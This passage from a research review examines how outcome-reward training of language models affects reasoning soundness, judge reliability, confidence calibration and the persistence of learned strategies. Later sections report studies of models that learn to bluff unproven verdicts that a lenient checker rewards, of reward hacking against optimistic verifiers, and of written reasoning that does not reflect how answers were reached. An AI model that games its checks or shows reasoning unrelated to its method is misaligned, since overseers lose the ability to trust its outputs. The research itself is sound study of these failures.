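Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the same model after outcome training. On Pass@K, the base model caught up with the trained one as K grew and could overtake it, as earlier researchers had found. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every K up to 1,024. The gap was widest on AIME 2025, which the base model could not have memorised.

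Wen and colleagues also read the reasoning behind some of the untrained model's correct answers. One problem was to count the rectangles that fit inside a regular 12-sided polygon if every side of the rectangle lies along a side or diagonal of the polygon. The model left out most of the diagonals, counted pairs of lines that need not form rectangles, got 630 and halved it to reach the correct answer, 315. The untrained model's high Pass@K on hard problems is partly due to solutions like this.

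The advantage was small on MATH-500 and AMC23, two easier sets of problems that the untrained model could already solve with sound reasoning given enough attempts. There was no advantage on Minerva, which contains many physics problems, whereas the training problems were all mathematics with whole-number answers.

### How both findings can hold

Sound reasoning can become much more common even if the proportion of correct answers reached through flawed reasoning stays the same. For example, if accuracy rises from 40% to 70% and that proportion stays at 30%, the share of all answers that are both correct and soundly reasoned rises from 28% to 49%.

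| Per 100 attempts | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, sound reasoning | 28 | 49 |
| Correct answer, flawed reasoning | 12 | 21 |
| Wrong answer | 60 | 30 |

The number of correct answers with sound reasoning increases by 21, which raises CoT-Pass@1 from 28% to 49%, as Wen and colleagues would expect. The number of correct answers with flawed reasoning, which also earn a reward, increases by 9 and nearly doubles.

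If every wrong answer in this example came from unsound reasoning, unsound attempts fall from 72 to 51 per 100. The theorem predicts a fall like this. But the share of unsound attempts that pass rises from 12/72, or 17%, to 21/51, or 41%. The higher pass rate could be harmless if a better model makes small slips in arguments that otherwise work. It could also mean that training has selected methods that pass the check despite being flawed, as in the example of cancelling digits.

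The overall share of correct answers with flawed reasoning can also stay flat while the share falls on every kind of problem. Suppose a model starts with 80 correct answers on easy problems, 20 of them flawed, and 20 on hard problems, 10 of them flawed, so that 30% are flawed overall. After training, it has 100 correct answers on easy problems, 20 of them flawed, and 80 on hard problems, 34 of them flawed. The flawed share has fallen from 25% to 20% on easy problems and from 50% to 42.5% on hard ones, but it is still 30% overall (54 of 180) because hard problems now make up more of the correct answers. Ding and colleagues' run may have followed this pattern, since they found more flawed positives on problems that a model seldom solves.

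Wen and colleagues reproduced the training of Qwen2.5-32B and tracked, for each problem, the share of correct answers that had sound reasoning. This share rose slowly from the first steps, both on problems the model had solved at least once in 64 attempts before training and on those it had never solved. On the never-solved problems, accuracy improved faster than the share with sound reasoning.

It also stopped before all the flaws were gone. After 400 steps, the model answered most of the fully optimised training problems correctly almost every time, but the median sound share on them was only about 0.7. Because nearly every rollout passed, those problems produced almost no updates that could remove the remaining flaws. Of these audits, this one comes closest to showing that success can make flawed reasoning persist, though it does not show that the model repeated the same flaw each time.

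Another test by Wen and colleagues does not depend on anyone judging the steps. They took solutions that the model had written at different stages of training and trained a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-32B to imitate those from each stage. Copies trained on later solutions did better on AIME, and those trained on the final model's solutions nearly matched its accuracy. Even solutions that the judge had marked as flawed became better teaching material as the original model's training went on, so the later ones contained something that helped on new problems despite their errors.

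### Mistakes by the judges

All the large audits depend on a model's ability to spot invalid steps. Ding and colleagues tested several judges on correct answers whose reasoning already had labels. Qwen3-32B, the judge in their audit, missed 9% of the real flaws, and 15% of its reports were false alarms. Qwen3-4B-Instruct missed only 2%, but 31% of its reports were false alarms. Several judges flagged trivial matters such as unsimplified fractions.

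Mang and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro and compared it with human annotators on 859 correct answers from two trained models.

| Benchmark | Correct answers | Flawed according to annotators | Flawed according to Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 71 | 41% | 51% |
| AMC 2023 | 236 | 45% | 52% |
| MATH-500 | 316 | 14% | 30% |
| OlympiadBench | 236 | 53% | 58% |
| All four | 859 | 35% | 45% |

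The paper describes Gemini as making very few false accusations and cites a precision of 98.1%. But that figure is the share of solutions Gemini accepted that the annotators also accepted, so it doesn't measure false accusations. Of the 388 solutions Gemini rejected, the annotators found 93 (24%) to be sound. On MATH-500, they judged more than half of its rejections to be wrong.

False alarms can also make a decline in flawed solutions look smaller than it is. Gemini rejected 17% of the solutions that annotators considered sound and 97% of those they considered flawed. At those rates, if the true flawed share fell from 20% to 10%, the measured share would fall from 33% to 25%. A measured share that barely moves, like the one in Ding and colleagues' run, may therefore understate real progress.

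CoT-Pass@K is sensitive to the opposite error, in which the judge accepts flawed reasoning. With 1,024 attempts at a problem, a model may produce dozens of lucky answers, and it gets credit if the judge accepts just one. If there are 40 lucky answers and the judge wrongly accepts 5% of them on average, the chance that it accepts at least one is 87%. This error would mostly raise the untrained model's score, so it is unlikely to explain the trained model's lead.

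An overly strict judge might explain part of this result. Wen and colleagues prompted their judge, a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 8 billion parameters, to look for missing steps as well as wrong ones. Outcome training tends to make solutions longer, and a longer solution may pass only because it includes steps that a shorter one left implicit. Wen and colleagues mention that the model may have learned to write reasoning in which this judge finds no errors.

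To limit both problems, they had the judge check each solution three times and reported results separately for requiring one, two or all three approvals. If each check had an independent 10% chance of accepting a flawed solution, only 0.1% of flawed solutions would get three approvals. The actual share is higher because a model that misjudges an argument once is likely to misjudge it again.

### When the written reasoning isn't the method

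An audit of a model's written reasoning assumes that it shows how the model got its answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption with two measures.

Causal importance measures how much the model needs its written reasoning. The researchers cut the reasoning off after each token, forced the model to answer at once, and recorded the probability it gave to its original answer. They compared each of these probabilities with the one after the full reasoning, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The score is the average divergence over all the cuts. If the probability stays at 0.9 throughout, the score is 0. If it is 0.1 for the first half of the reasoning and 0.9 afterwards, the score is about 0.27 (with logarithms to base 2).

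Sufficiency measures whether a reader could get the answer from the reasoning alone. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, is given the reasoning with the answer deleted, once with the question and once without it. The reasoning scores 1 if GPT-4o-mini gives the same answer both times and 0 otherwise. This test is lenient because it doesn't check the steps or whether the answer is right.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with outcome rewards on 40 kinds of puzzle and calculation. The causal importance of the model's written reasoning fell on 19 of them, and its sufficiency fell on 17. After training, causal importance was below 0.1 on 18 tasks, meaning that the answer was largely determined before the model wrote any reasoning. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

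As a further check, they trained the model to answer without reasoning. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, this worked about as well as training with reasoning, and slightly better on average, so the written reasoning on those tasks had contributed little to the model's performance. On the other tasks, reasoning gave an advantage of 18 points.

One such task is applying a series of operations to a matrix. The model's accuracy improved while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan with no intermediate matrices. An auditor would call this a flawed positive, but luck is unlikely to explain steadily rising accuracy on answers with so many possible values. The model had probably learned to compute the result without writing down its method. Readers can't tell from the text whether that method was sound or a shortcut. A model could also recall an answer and then write a flawless derivation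 of it, which any audit would accept.

### Flawed steps and lucky answers

Even where the reasoning does lead to the answer, an error in it may play no part in the result. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) classified the errors in 24 solutions that had reached correct answers:

| Role of the error | Solutions |
|---|---|
| In an abandoned line of thought, or repaired before the conclusion | 8 |
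| In a side remark | 7 |
| In a number or formula, but too small to change the conclusion | 7 |
| In the argument that supported the answer | 2 |

Only the last two were lucky. In one of them, the question was how a mute on a violin's bridge changes the parameters of a model of the instrument, and the answer was right partly because of an effect that the argument had not established. With so few cases, 2 in 24 is a weak estimate of how often a correct answer with flawed reasoning is lucky. Reviewers also disagreed most about exploratory reasoning, the category that contained the most errors. Audits also differ in how they treat exploratory reasoning. Mang and colleagues told their judge to ignore errors that the model corrected itself, while Ding and colleagues suggest that a success which depends on long self-correction could count as a kind of flawed positive.

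In Mang and colleagues' study, Gemini's analysis found an error in two correct solutions to the same problem, but only one of them was correct by luck. In the problem, each round reflects a point in the x-axis, moves it up by 2 and reflects it in the y-axis. After six rounds the point is at (−7, −1), and the task is to find where it started. One model undid the three steps of a round but counted each step as a whole round, so it went back two rounds instead of six. Its answer was right only because two rounds return any point to where it started. The other model proved that two rounds cancel out and gave the right answer, then made an arithmetic slip while double-checking.

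The two models' methods would give different answers if the first reflection were also in the y-axis. Each round would then raise the point by 2, and the starting point would be (−7, −13). The first model's method of going back two rounds would give (−7, −5), which is wrong, while the second model's method of working out what a round does would still succeed. Ding, Mang and Wen and their colleagues judged written steps and did not rerun each flawed method on altered problems. Their rates are therefore a rough upper limit on the share of correct answers that came from visibly lucky reasoning, and the true share could be much lower.

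## Measurements of confidence before and after training

An audit can show that flawed reasoning earned a reward, but not how certain the model became of that reasoning. Most researchers who have measured certainty during outcome training found that it grows, on wrong answers as well as right ones. However, they measured several different quantities, and a model can become more certain for reasons unrelated to luck.

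### Why entropy falls

In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming. Policy entropy fell to near zero when they did nothing to prevent it. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in performance occurred in the first 200 of 2,400 updates.

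Their explanation starts with a single update. Under plain policy gradient, each option's logit changes by

step size × probability × advantage

and the entropy of the policy changes by approximately

−step size × covariance(log probability, probability × advantage)

The covariance is positive when more likely options tend to have higher advantages. Suppose a policy uses method A 80% of the time and method B 20% of the time, and only A passes. The mean reward is 0.8, so A has an advantage of +0.2 and B has an advantage of −0.8. The covariance is then +0.07, and with a step size of 1 the entropy falls from 0.50 to about 0.43 (in natural logarithms). If only B passes, the signs reverse and the entropy rises to about 0.57.

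The formula has no term for whether a method is sound. When a rare method succeeds by luck, reinforcing it raises the policy's entropy at first, and entropy starts to fall only once that method has become the more common one. If the lucky method already dominates the policy, reinforcing it lowers entropy from the start.

To test the formula, Cui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and treated each whole response as one option. The covariance was large early on, when entropy fell fastest, and stayed positive afterwards. They infer that the model's likely responses to training problems were usually correct. The covariance was also higher on easy problems than on hard ones. This suggests that much of the drop in entropy happens on problems the model already handles well, rather than on hard problems, where luck probably accounts for more of the successes.

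In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trace entropy collapse to tokens with positive advantages. Likely tokens appear in most rollouts, so successes mainly make those tokens likelier, while failures mainly make them less likely. The researchers tested this by training models only on tokens with positive advantages or only on tokens with negative ones.

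| Tokens used in training | Final entropy, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Average accuracy, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Final entropy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.018 | 45.0% | 0.038 |
| Advantage zero or positive | 0.015 | 42.3% | 0.028 |
| Advantage zero or negative | 0.884 | 42.7% | 2.180 |

Before training, the Qwen model had an entropy of about 0.37 and an average accuracy of 20.4% on the five mathematics benchmarks. Training with only penalties for failure produced most of the gain in accuracy and left the model with more entropy than it started with. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) adds up the effects of individual tokens and reports a compatible result, that under GRPO, updates that lower entropy consistently outweigh those that raise it.

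The covariance formula is less reliable at predicting how entropy changes in real training. Jin and colleagues measured the covariance in five training set-ups and found that it correlated only weakly with the actual changes in entropy. They suspect that the optimiser causes the mismatch, because the derivation assumes plain gradient steps, whereas developers usually train language models with AdamW, which adapts the step size for each parameter. *Exploration vs Exploitation* also reports observations that contradict the formula's prediction, and points to the effect of clipping on entropy.

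Training settings also affect entropy. In Jin and colleagues' runs, final entropy was 0.118 when they used each batch of rollouts for one update and 0.018 when they used it for four. It also fell to 0.024 when they trained on 616 similar problems instead of about 17,000, although average accuracy was slightly higher (45.1% against 44.1%). A narrow training set is also less likely to expose a coincidental method, so the policy may become most concentrated when its methods are tested least.

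### Entropy and accuracy

Cui and colleagues found that a simple curve described the relationship between accuracy and entropy in their runs:

accuracy = −a × exp(entropy) + b

The constants a and b depend on the model and the training data. A curve fitted to the first 36 training steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 with an average error of about one percentage point. The paper describes this relationship as the policy trading entropy for performance. If that is right, a model that improves without interventions on entropy will also become more certain, whether or not luck plays any part.

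Models do not seem to have to lose entropy to gain accuracy. Jin and colleagues added a term to the training objective that kept entropy near its original level. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose higher than in the ordinary run, and average accuracy across the five benchmarks was about the same (45.4% against 45.0%). Cui and colleagues caution that other models and training data have produced different entropy patterns.

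Low entropy can also be a sign of healthy training. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from reinforcement learning runs, describes some low-entropy runs as "productive sharpening" and advises interpreting entropy alongside validation results.

### Confidence on wrong answers

Jin and colleagues also measured the probabilities each model assigned to the tokens in its own solutions. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B assigned higher average probabilities to its correct solutions than to its incorrect ones. GRPO raised both averages and narrowed the gap between them. Jin and colleagues then varied a term in the training objective that pushes entropy up or down. The more it pushed entropy down, the more the probabilities rose and the gap narrowed. Because they set the term themselves, this is stronger evidence of a causal link than a correlation between unrelated runs would be.

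The rise in probability is nearly the same finding as the fall in entropy, because a policy's entropy is by definition minus the average log probability of the tokens it samples. The narrower gap is a separate finding, and it means that token probabilities became a poorer guide to which solutions were right. Some narrowing is expected, though, when both averages approach the maximum of 1. Jin and colleagues call the change miscalibration, but a token's probability measures how predictable the text is, and a solution made entirely of predictable tokens can still be wrong.

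Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, used a measure of overconfidence called positive calibration error (PCE). It works like ECE but counts only the confidence bands in which confidence exceeds accuracy:

PCE = sum over overconfident bands of (share of answers in the band) × (confidence − accuracy)

Suppose half of a model's answers have an average confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.55, while the other half have an average confidence of 0.60 and an accuracy of 0.70. The gaps are 0.40 and 0.10, so the ECE is 0.25. Only the first half is overconfident, so the PCE is 0.20.

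They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, with its extended "thinking" mode turned off, and tested it on AIME 2024 with eight answers per problem.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | about 0.88 | above 0.98 |
| Variance of confidence | 0.006 | about 0.001 |
| PCE | 0.312 | 0.362 |

After training, the model was more confident, and nearly equally so in all its answers, so its confidence did little to separate good answers from bad ones. Ma and colleagues chose PCE because improved accuracy alone can lower ECE. It can also lower PCE, which makes the rise in PCE more notable in a run that improved accuracy. However, the rise of 0.05 is modest, and the test had only 30 problems. The model was also substantially overconfident before this training, as were all the other models Ma and colleagues tested.

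It is unclear which measure of confidence was used for these figures. Ma and colleagues describe three: the product of token probabilities over the whole response, the probability a model states in words, and agreement among several sampled answers. The first is unlikely here, because a 500-token solution would need an average token probability of about 0.9997 to reach 0.88. The figures could come from either of the other two, or from token probabilities combined in some other way.

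Ma and colleagues also offer a proof that outcome training inherently produces overconfidence, but they overstate the result. They state that, without a term to preserve entropy, every policy that maximises accuracy puts all its probability on a single correct response. As Lochab and colleagues point out, a policy that spreads its rollouts over several correct responses earns the same reward, so a fully concentrated policy is only one of the optimal policies.

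### Did training reinforce the errors?

Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfident Errors Need Stronger Correction*, examined individual wrong rollouts. They define a rollout's confidence shift as

c = log(probability under the trained model ÷ probability under the original model)

A positive c means that training made the rollout more probable, and a doubling of its probability gives c = 0.69. Two Qwen models were trained with GRPO, and the shift was measured every 25 steps using 32 rollouts for each held-out problem. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a substantial fraction of the wrong rollouts became much more probable than under the original model, and this group grew as training continued.

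Xu and colleagues describe these rollouts as reasoning paths that training has "spuriously reinforced". If they are right, this is close to direct evidence that outcome training makes models more certain of methods that worked by coincidence. But the same pattern would appear if training sharpened the policy in general.

Suppose a model gives one wrong answer to a held-out problem with probability 0.5, the right answer with probability 0.3 and another wrong answer with probability 0.2. Training on other problems then sharpens the policy, which we can imitate by squaring these probabilities and rescaling them to add up to 1. They become about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. The first wrong answer now has a confidence shift of +0.27 and accounts for 86% of the wrong rollouts, although training never rewarded it. Sharpening helps on problems where the model's most likely answer is right, so training on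 those problems could reinforce sharpening and make the model less accurate on this one.

The sampling method also biases the results towards positive shifts, because Xu and colleagues drew their rollouts from the trained model, which produces a response more often if training has made it more probable. The average of c over all the trained model's rollouts can't be negative, whatever caused the policy to change. The average over wrong rollouts alone can be negative if wrong answers become rarer, so the sampling method did not guarantee their finding.

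A wrong rollout can even gain probability during the update that penalises it. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) derives how the log probability of rollout i changes:

change in log probability of i = step size × sum over all rollouts j of (advantage of j × similarity of i and j)

Here, similarity is the inner product of the two rollouts' gradients, which measures how far an update that favours one also favours the other. In the earlier group of eight with two successes, the advantages were +1.73 for each success and −0.58 for each failure. If one failed rollout has a similarity of 1 to itself, 0.9 to each success and 0.1 to each of the other five failures, the sum is 2 × 1.73 × 0.9 − 0.58 − 5 × 0.58 × 0.1 ≈ +2.2. This rollout becomes more probable because it resembles the successful ones. The steps it shares with them may have been sound, and it may have failed because of one slip near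 the end.

Jin and colleagues' experiment with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct supports the idea that errors can become more probable without being rewarded. In one run, they trained the model only on tokens with zero or negative advantages, so no success was directly reinforced. The average probability the model gave to the tokens in its wrong solutions still rose. They measured this on each model's own solutions rather than one fixed set, so the result does not show whether particular errors became more probable during training.

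Xu and colleagues believe that overconfident errors crowd out valid reasoning, but their results are mixed. On MATH-500, GRPO lowered Pass@32 in all three models they tested, for example from 93.5% to 91.3% in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On the harder AIME 2025, it raised Pass@32 from 26.7% to 33.7% in the same model and from 19.6% to 29.8% in Qwen3-8B-Base. They also found that penalizing errors with a positive shift more heavily made those errors less common. The penalty would have this effect whether the errors came from lucky rewards or from sharpening.

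A positive shift doesn't show why a rollout became more probable, so to tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to record which methods earned rewards by coincidence during training. They could then check whether wrong rollouts with large positive shifts use those methods more often than other wrong rollouts do.

### When outcomes really are random

In mathematics, a solution that passes by coincidence has usually reached a fixed right answer. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) studied a case where the outcome itself depends partly on chance. A model states a probability q that an event will happen, and its reward is log(q) if the event happens and log(1 − q) if it does not. Like the Brier score, this is a proper scoring rule.

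They compared four training algorithms: GRPO, GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out), and PPO. RLOO compares each rollout's reward with the average of the others in its group. PPO trains a second model to predict the reward and uses that prediction as the baseline.

The first experiment used 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories. Each category had a true rate of "yes" answers, drawn at random between 0% and 100%. A table of adjustable scores stood in for the language model and chose one of 99 probabilities, from 1% to 99%, for each category. After training with GRPO, it predicted 99% for every category with a true rate above 50% and 1% for every category with a true rate below 50%. The other three algorithms produced well-calibrated predictions.

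In the second experiment, Qwen3-4B predicted the results of real biological experiments. Researchers had disrupted individual genes in cells with the gene-editing tool CRISPR and recorded how the activity of other genes changed. The model had to output the probability that disrupting a given gene would have a strong effect on a particular pattern of gene activity. Bereket and Leskovec tested it on disrupted genes that were not in the training data.

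| Algorithm | ECE, artificial questions | ECE, gene experiments | Accuracy, gene experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 67% |

ECE here compares the predicted probability of the event with how often it happened. The ECE of 0.239 is about what such extreme predictions should give. Rates drawn evenly between 50% and 100% average 75%, so a prediction of 99% is too high by 0.24 on average. Accuracy measures only whether the prediction was on the right side of 50%. It was almost the same for all four algorithms, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed the problem.

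The cause lies in how GRPO weights good and bad luck. Suppose an event has a true probability of 70%, and a group of four rollouts predicts 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. If the event happens, the four rewards are close together, with a standard deviation of 0.15, and the 90% prediction does best. If it does not happen, the rewards are far apart, with a standard deviation of 0.52, and the 90% prediction does much worse than the others. That heavy loss is what should discourage overconfidence. Dividing by the standard deviation shrinks the heavy loss and magnifies the small gain, so that the two outcomes have a similar scale. Weighting them by their probabilities gives these expected advantages:

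| Prediction | Without the division | With the division |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | +0.03 | −0.64 |
| 70% (true probability) | +0.05 | −0.09 |
| 80% | +0.02 | +0.29 |
| 90% | −0.10 | +0.44 |

The division shifts what training favours from the true probability to the most overconfident prediction. As the policy moves towards higher predictions, the difference between the two standard deviations grows and the bias becomes stronger, which is why the predictions rose to 99%.

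Removing the division fixes the problem. Bereket and Leskovec proved that the expected advantage is then proportional to the true advantage, with the same factor of (G − 1)/G that d'Aliberti and colleagues derived for Dr. GRPO. Clipping did not noticeably affect calibration in either experiment.

The overconfidence in these experiments therefore comes from one algorithmic choice, not from outcome rewards in general. All four algorithms trained on outcomes that depended partly on luck. A forecast of 99% for an event with a true probability of 70% earned a high reward whenever the event happened. Three of the algorithms still improved forecasts, because the losses when such events didn't happen outweighed those rewards.

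The result does not carry over directly to ordinary training on mathematics, where the reward is 1 or 0 and does not depend on a stated probability. With those rewards, dividing by the standard deviation changes the size of the update for each problem but not which rollouts in a group are reinforced. Removing the division may therefore do little to reduce the overconfidence that Ma and colleagues measured. A pass-or-fail reward also creates a different incentive on random events, because the best policy always gives the likelier answer, even though the event is uncertain. If an event has a 70% probability, a model that always answers "yes" is right 70% of the time, while a model that answers "yes" 70% of the time and "no" otherwise is right only 58% of the time.

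### The probability of the final answer

A convenient measure of a model's confidence is the probability it gives to the token that states its decision, such as "B" or "Unsafe". *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues) found that this probability carries little information about whether the decision is right.

Before outcome training, 64 responses per question were sampled from three Qwen3 models. Depending on the model and the dataset, between 94.6% and 99.9% of the responses had a decision token with a probability above 0.99, whether the decision was right or wrong. GRPO could not train the models to prefer responses with more moderate probabilities, because there were almost none to reward.

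The researchers next replaced the model's reasoning about a question with reasoning from another question that led to a different decision. The model switched to the new decision in 92% to 100% of cases, and the new decision token again had a probability close to 1. The token's probability therefore reflects how clearly the written reasoning points to a decision, not how good the reasoning is. Reasoning that reaches the right answer by luck and ends with "so the answer is B" would make the model nearly certain to choose B, just as sound reasoning would.

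After GRPO, the distribution of these probabilities looked almost the same as before. The ECE of the smallest model on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, fell from 0.299 to 0.244, mainly because its accuracy rose from 67.5% to 73.7%. Supervised training, in which the model learned to imitate correct decisions, reduced ECE to 0.074. However, that model answered without reasoning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

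By this measure, the model was already extremely confident before outcome training and remained so afterward. The difference from Ma and colleagues' result may be partly due to the starting points, since confidence of 0.88 can rise much further than confidence above 0.99. The model's uncertainty may instead appear as disagreement between rollouts. If the reasoning leads to A in six of ten rollouts and to B in the other four, the decision token can have a probability of 0.99 in every rollout even though the policy is split between A and B.

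### Certainty about a particular method

Attachment to a method that worked by coincidence is different from low entropy or high stated confidence. The model that always picks option B reports only 25% confidence. Another model might switch between five unsound methods and report 99% confidence every time. Its stated confidence would be far too high, but it wouldn't be attached to any one of those methods. A third might use only the proper method and justifiably report 99% confidence.

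| Study | What the researchers measured | Separate results for wrong answers | Identified the method used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Policy entropy | No | No |
| Jin and colleagues | Policy entropy and token probabilities | Yes | No |
| Xu and colleagues | Change in the probability of each rollout | Yes | No |
| Ma and colleagues | Average confidence and PCE | No, but PCE captures excess confidence | No |
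| Bereket and Leskovec | Stated probability of a random event | Not applicable | No |
| Yaldiz and colleagues | Probability of the decision token | Yes | No |

The last column shows why these results are hard to apply to coincidental success. Even Xu and colleagues, who followed single rollouts, did not establish which method each rollout used or whether that method had ever passed by luck. None of these measurements used a probe to look for doubt in the model's activations. The comparison of base and trained models in the work on RLCR, a method that scores stated confidence during training, also covers answers in general rather than coincidental successes.

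In the experiments with planted coincidences, by contrast, the researchers knew the method but did not measure the model's stated confidence in it. Asking the model in *Spurious Tool Use*, before and after training, how likely a search was to help, with and without the cue, would show whether its stated confidence in the search had risen along with its use.

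## Tests of whether a learned strategy can be undone

A model can assign a strategy a probability near 1 and still drop it within a few updates once it no longer earns reward. Researchers test whether this will happen by changing the reward, the task or the training history and observing what the model does next.

### Why a strategy might persist

The simplest reason a learned strategy survives correction is that it still earns reward. If a correction blocks one version of an exploit but leaves another open, further training puts no pressure on the model to drop the behaviour.

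A strategy may also persist because the policy no longer samples anything else, so GRPO has nothing better to reinforce even after a perfect repair.

The habit may have generalised to tasks where it never earned a reward. Correcting the reward on the original task might then leave the habit in place on the others.

| Reason for persistence | Expected result of a full repair | Experiment that would isolate it |
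|---|---|---|
| The strategy still pays | The behaviour disappears | Change only the payoff |
| The policy no longer samples alternatives | The behaviour stays until an alternative happens to appear | Hold the repaired payoff fixed and vary how common the alternatives are |
| The habit has generalised | The behaviour may remain on other tasks | Test on tasks where training never rewarded it |

A check that every output passes also leaves a model's habits unchanged. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes a model trained to give a decision with reasons, using a check that covered only the decision. Nearly every rollout passed from the start, so 137 of the 150 training steps produced no learning signal. An exact check of the reasons, not used in training, scored them at 0.731 before training and 0.714 after, so their flaws persisted without spreading much.

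### A verdict that pays without proof

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied a choice between a claim that is always rewarded and one that is rewarded only with proof. Their motivating example is judging code. A test can show that a program is wrong but not that it is right, so if the reward is based on tests, a model is rewarded for calling a buggy program correct whenever the tests miss the bug.

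Most of the experiments use a logic task with known answers. The model is given facts, rules and a goal, and must output whether the goal follows. It can answer DERIVABLE and give a proof, or answer UNDERIVABLE and list everything that follows from the facts and rules. A program checks the proof or the list. The reward is 1 for a valid proof, b for DERIVABLE without one, r for UNDERIVABLE with a valid list, and 0 for UNDERIVABLE with an invalid list. On an underivable goal, answering DERIVABLE is a bluff that always earns b, while an honest attempt earns r only if the list is valid.

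If the model's lists are valid with probability p, an honest attempt earns p × r on average. The experiments calculate advantages as Dr. GRPO does, without the division by the standard deviation. A group that contains both bluffs and honest attempts then favours honesty, on average, if

p × r > b

Suppose b is 0.6, r is 0.737 and p is 0.77. An honest attempt earns about 0.57, so training favours the bluff. If p rises to 0.87, an honest attempt earns 0.64, and the same reward favours honesty.

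This comparison leaves out the derivable problems, where DERIVABLE is the right answer. Training on those problems also makes the model more likely to say DERIVABLE, and the change can carry over to underivable ones. To a first approximation, an update makes the model more honest exactly when

p × r ÷ b > 1 + κ

where p now gives more weight to problems on which the model still gives both verdicts. The extra term is

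κ = s × (W_o × c) ÷ (W_t × b)

W_o measures how mixed the model's verdicts still are on derivable problems, and W_t measures the same for underivable problems. c is the average difference in reward between right and wrong verdicts on derivable problems. The coupling s compares how far the verdict on an underivable problem moves after an update on a derivable problem with how far it moves after an update on another underivable problem. For one model before training, s was 1.03, W_o ÷ W_t was 1.57 and c was about 1. With b at 0.6, κ was about 2.7.

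A coupling that close to 1 means updates moved the verdict on both kinds of problem almost equally, as if the model had a single adjustable bias towards one word. The bandit proofs could not establish whether learning from one question carries over to others, but here it did so almost completely.

As the model becomes consistent on derivable problems, κ shrinks towards zero. When honesty earned only slightly more reward than bluffing, the models' honesty therefore fell before it rose again. Bottman and Oblomkov measure honesty as the share of new underivable problems that a model labels as underivable when it always picks the most likely token. This share fell from 99% to between 84% and 94%, then rose to between 94% and 98%.

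On code the dip was much deeper. A model with 3 billion parameters recognised 66% of buggy programs before training and none at step 30. When the researchers left correct programs out of the training set, the dip disappeared, but by step 30 the model was classifying every correct program as buggy.

### Equal pay at the start, different endings

A control experiment replaced the checker with a lottery. The lottery gave an UNDERIVABLE answer a reward of r with probability equal to the original model's success rate, whether or not the list was valid. The lottery and the checker therefore gave the same average reward when training began. The table shows honesty in four runs with each, starting from the same model with p × r at 95% of b.

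| Training step | Honesty with the checker | Honesty with the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88–90% | 83–89% |
| 60 | 30–48% | 0–21% |
| 100 | 38–82% | 0–1% |
| 160 | 68–85% | 0–1% |

Bluffing brought more reward at first under both schemes, so honesty fell in all eight runs. The checker rewarded only valid lists, and the model got better at writing them. Its success rate on new problems rose from 77% to 86–87%, above the 81% at which honesty starts to bring more reward than bluffing. By the end, the lists it wrote in training were valid 12 percentage points more often than the original model's. About 11 of those points came from getting better at writing lists and one from avoiding harder problems. The lottery gave no extra reward for improvement, so bluffing remained the better choice until honest attempts had almost disappeared.

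Bottman and Oblomkov call this a race, because honest attempts have to become good enough before they become too rare. Small differences in reward decide which happens first. One of two checked runs ended honest at 93% of break-even, and none did at 80%. They also recorded a forecast in advance that each of three runs on a harder version of the task had a 4–13% chance of recovering within 160 steps, and none recovered.

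The lottery is also an unusually direct test of lucky rewards. On the easier task, it rewarded 77.3% of invalid lists and 77.2% of valid ones. In the two lottery runs where r was high enough to keep honest attempts common, the share of valid lists stayed between 71% and 79% and finished at 77%, where it had started. Invalid lists did not become more common despite thousands of rewards, but the model also missed the improvement to 86–87% that the checker produced. The researchers counted only whether each list was valid, so a particular kind of invalid list could still have become more common while others became rarer.

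### The same payoff after different histories

The harder version of the task, with longer proofs, gives the best evidence that training history matters. One set of three runs used b = 0.6 and r = 0.831 from the start. In the other set, the model first trained for 200 steps under a more generous scheme that rewarded only valid proofs and lists, so bluffing on an underivable goal earned nothing. The researchers then switched it to the same b and r.

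| Steps at the final payoff | Honesty, trained there from the start | Honesty, generous phase first |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 37–51% | 84–88% |
| 40 | 4–15% | 67–82% |
| 100 | 22–37% | 83–91% |
| 160 | 20–47% | 78–82% |

The payoffs were the same for both models, but the generous phase had raised one model's success rate from 66% to 77%. After the switch, an honest attempt earned that model an average reward of 0.64, compared with 0.55 at first for the model without the generous phase. A bluff earned either model 0.60. Much of the difference between the models therefore arose because only the first initially earned more by being honest than by bluffing.

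That can't be all of it. By step 160, the models without a generous phase had success rates of 76–78%, so honesty now paid better for them as well, and yet they were at most 47% honest. The average push that one group gives towards honesty is proportional to

h(1 − h)(p × r − b)

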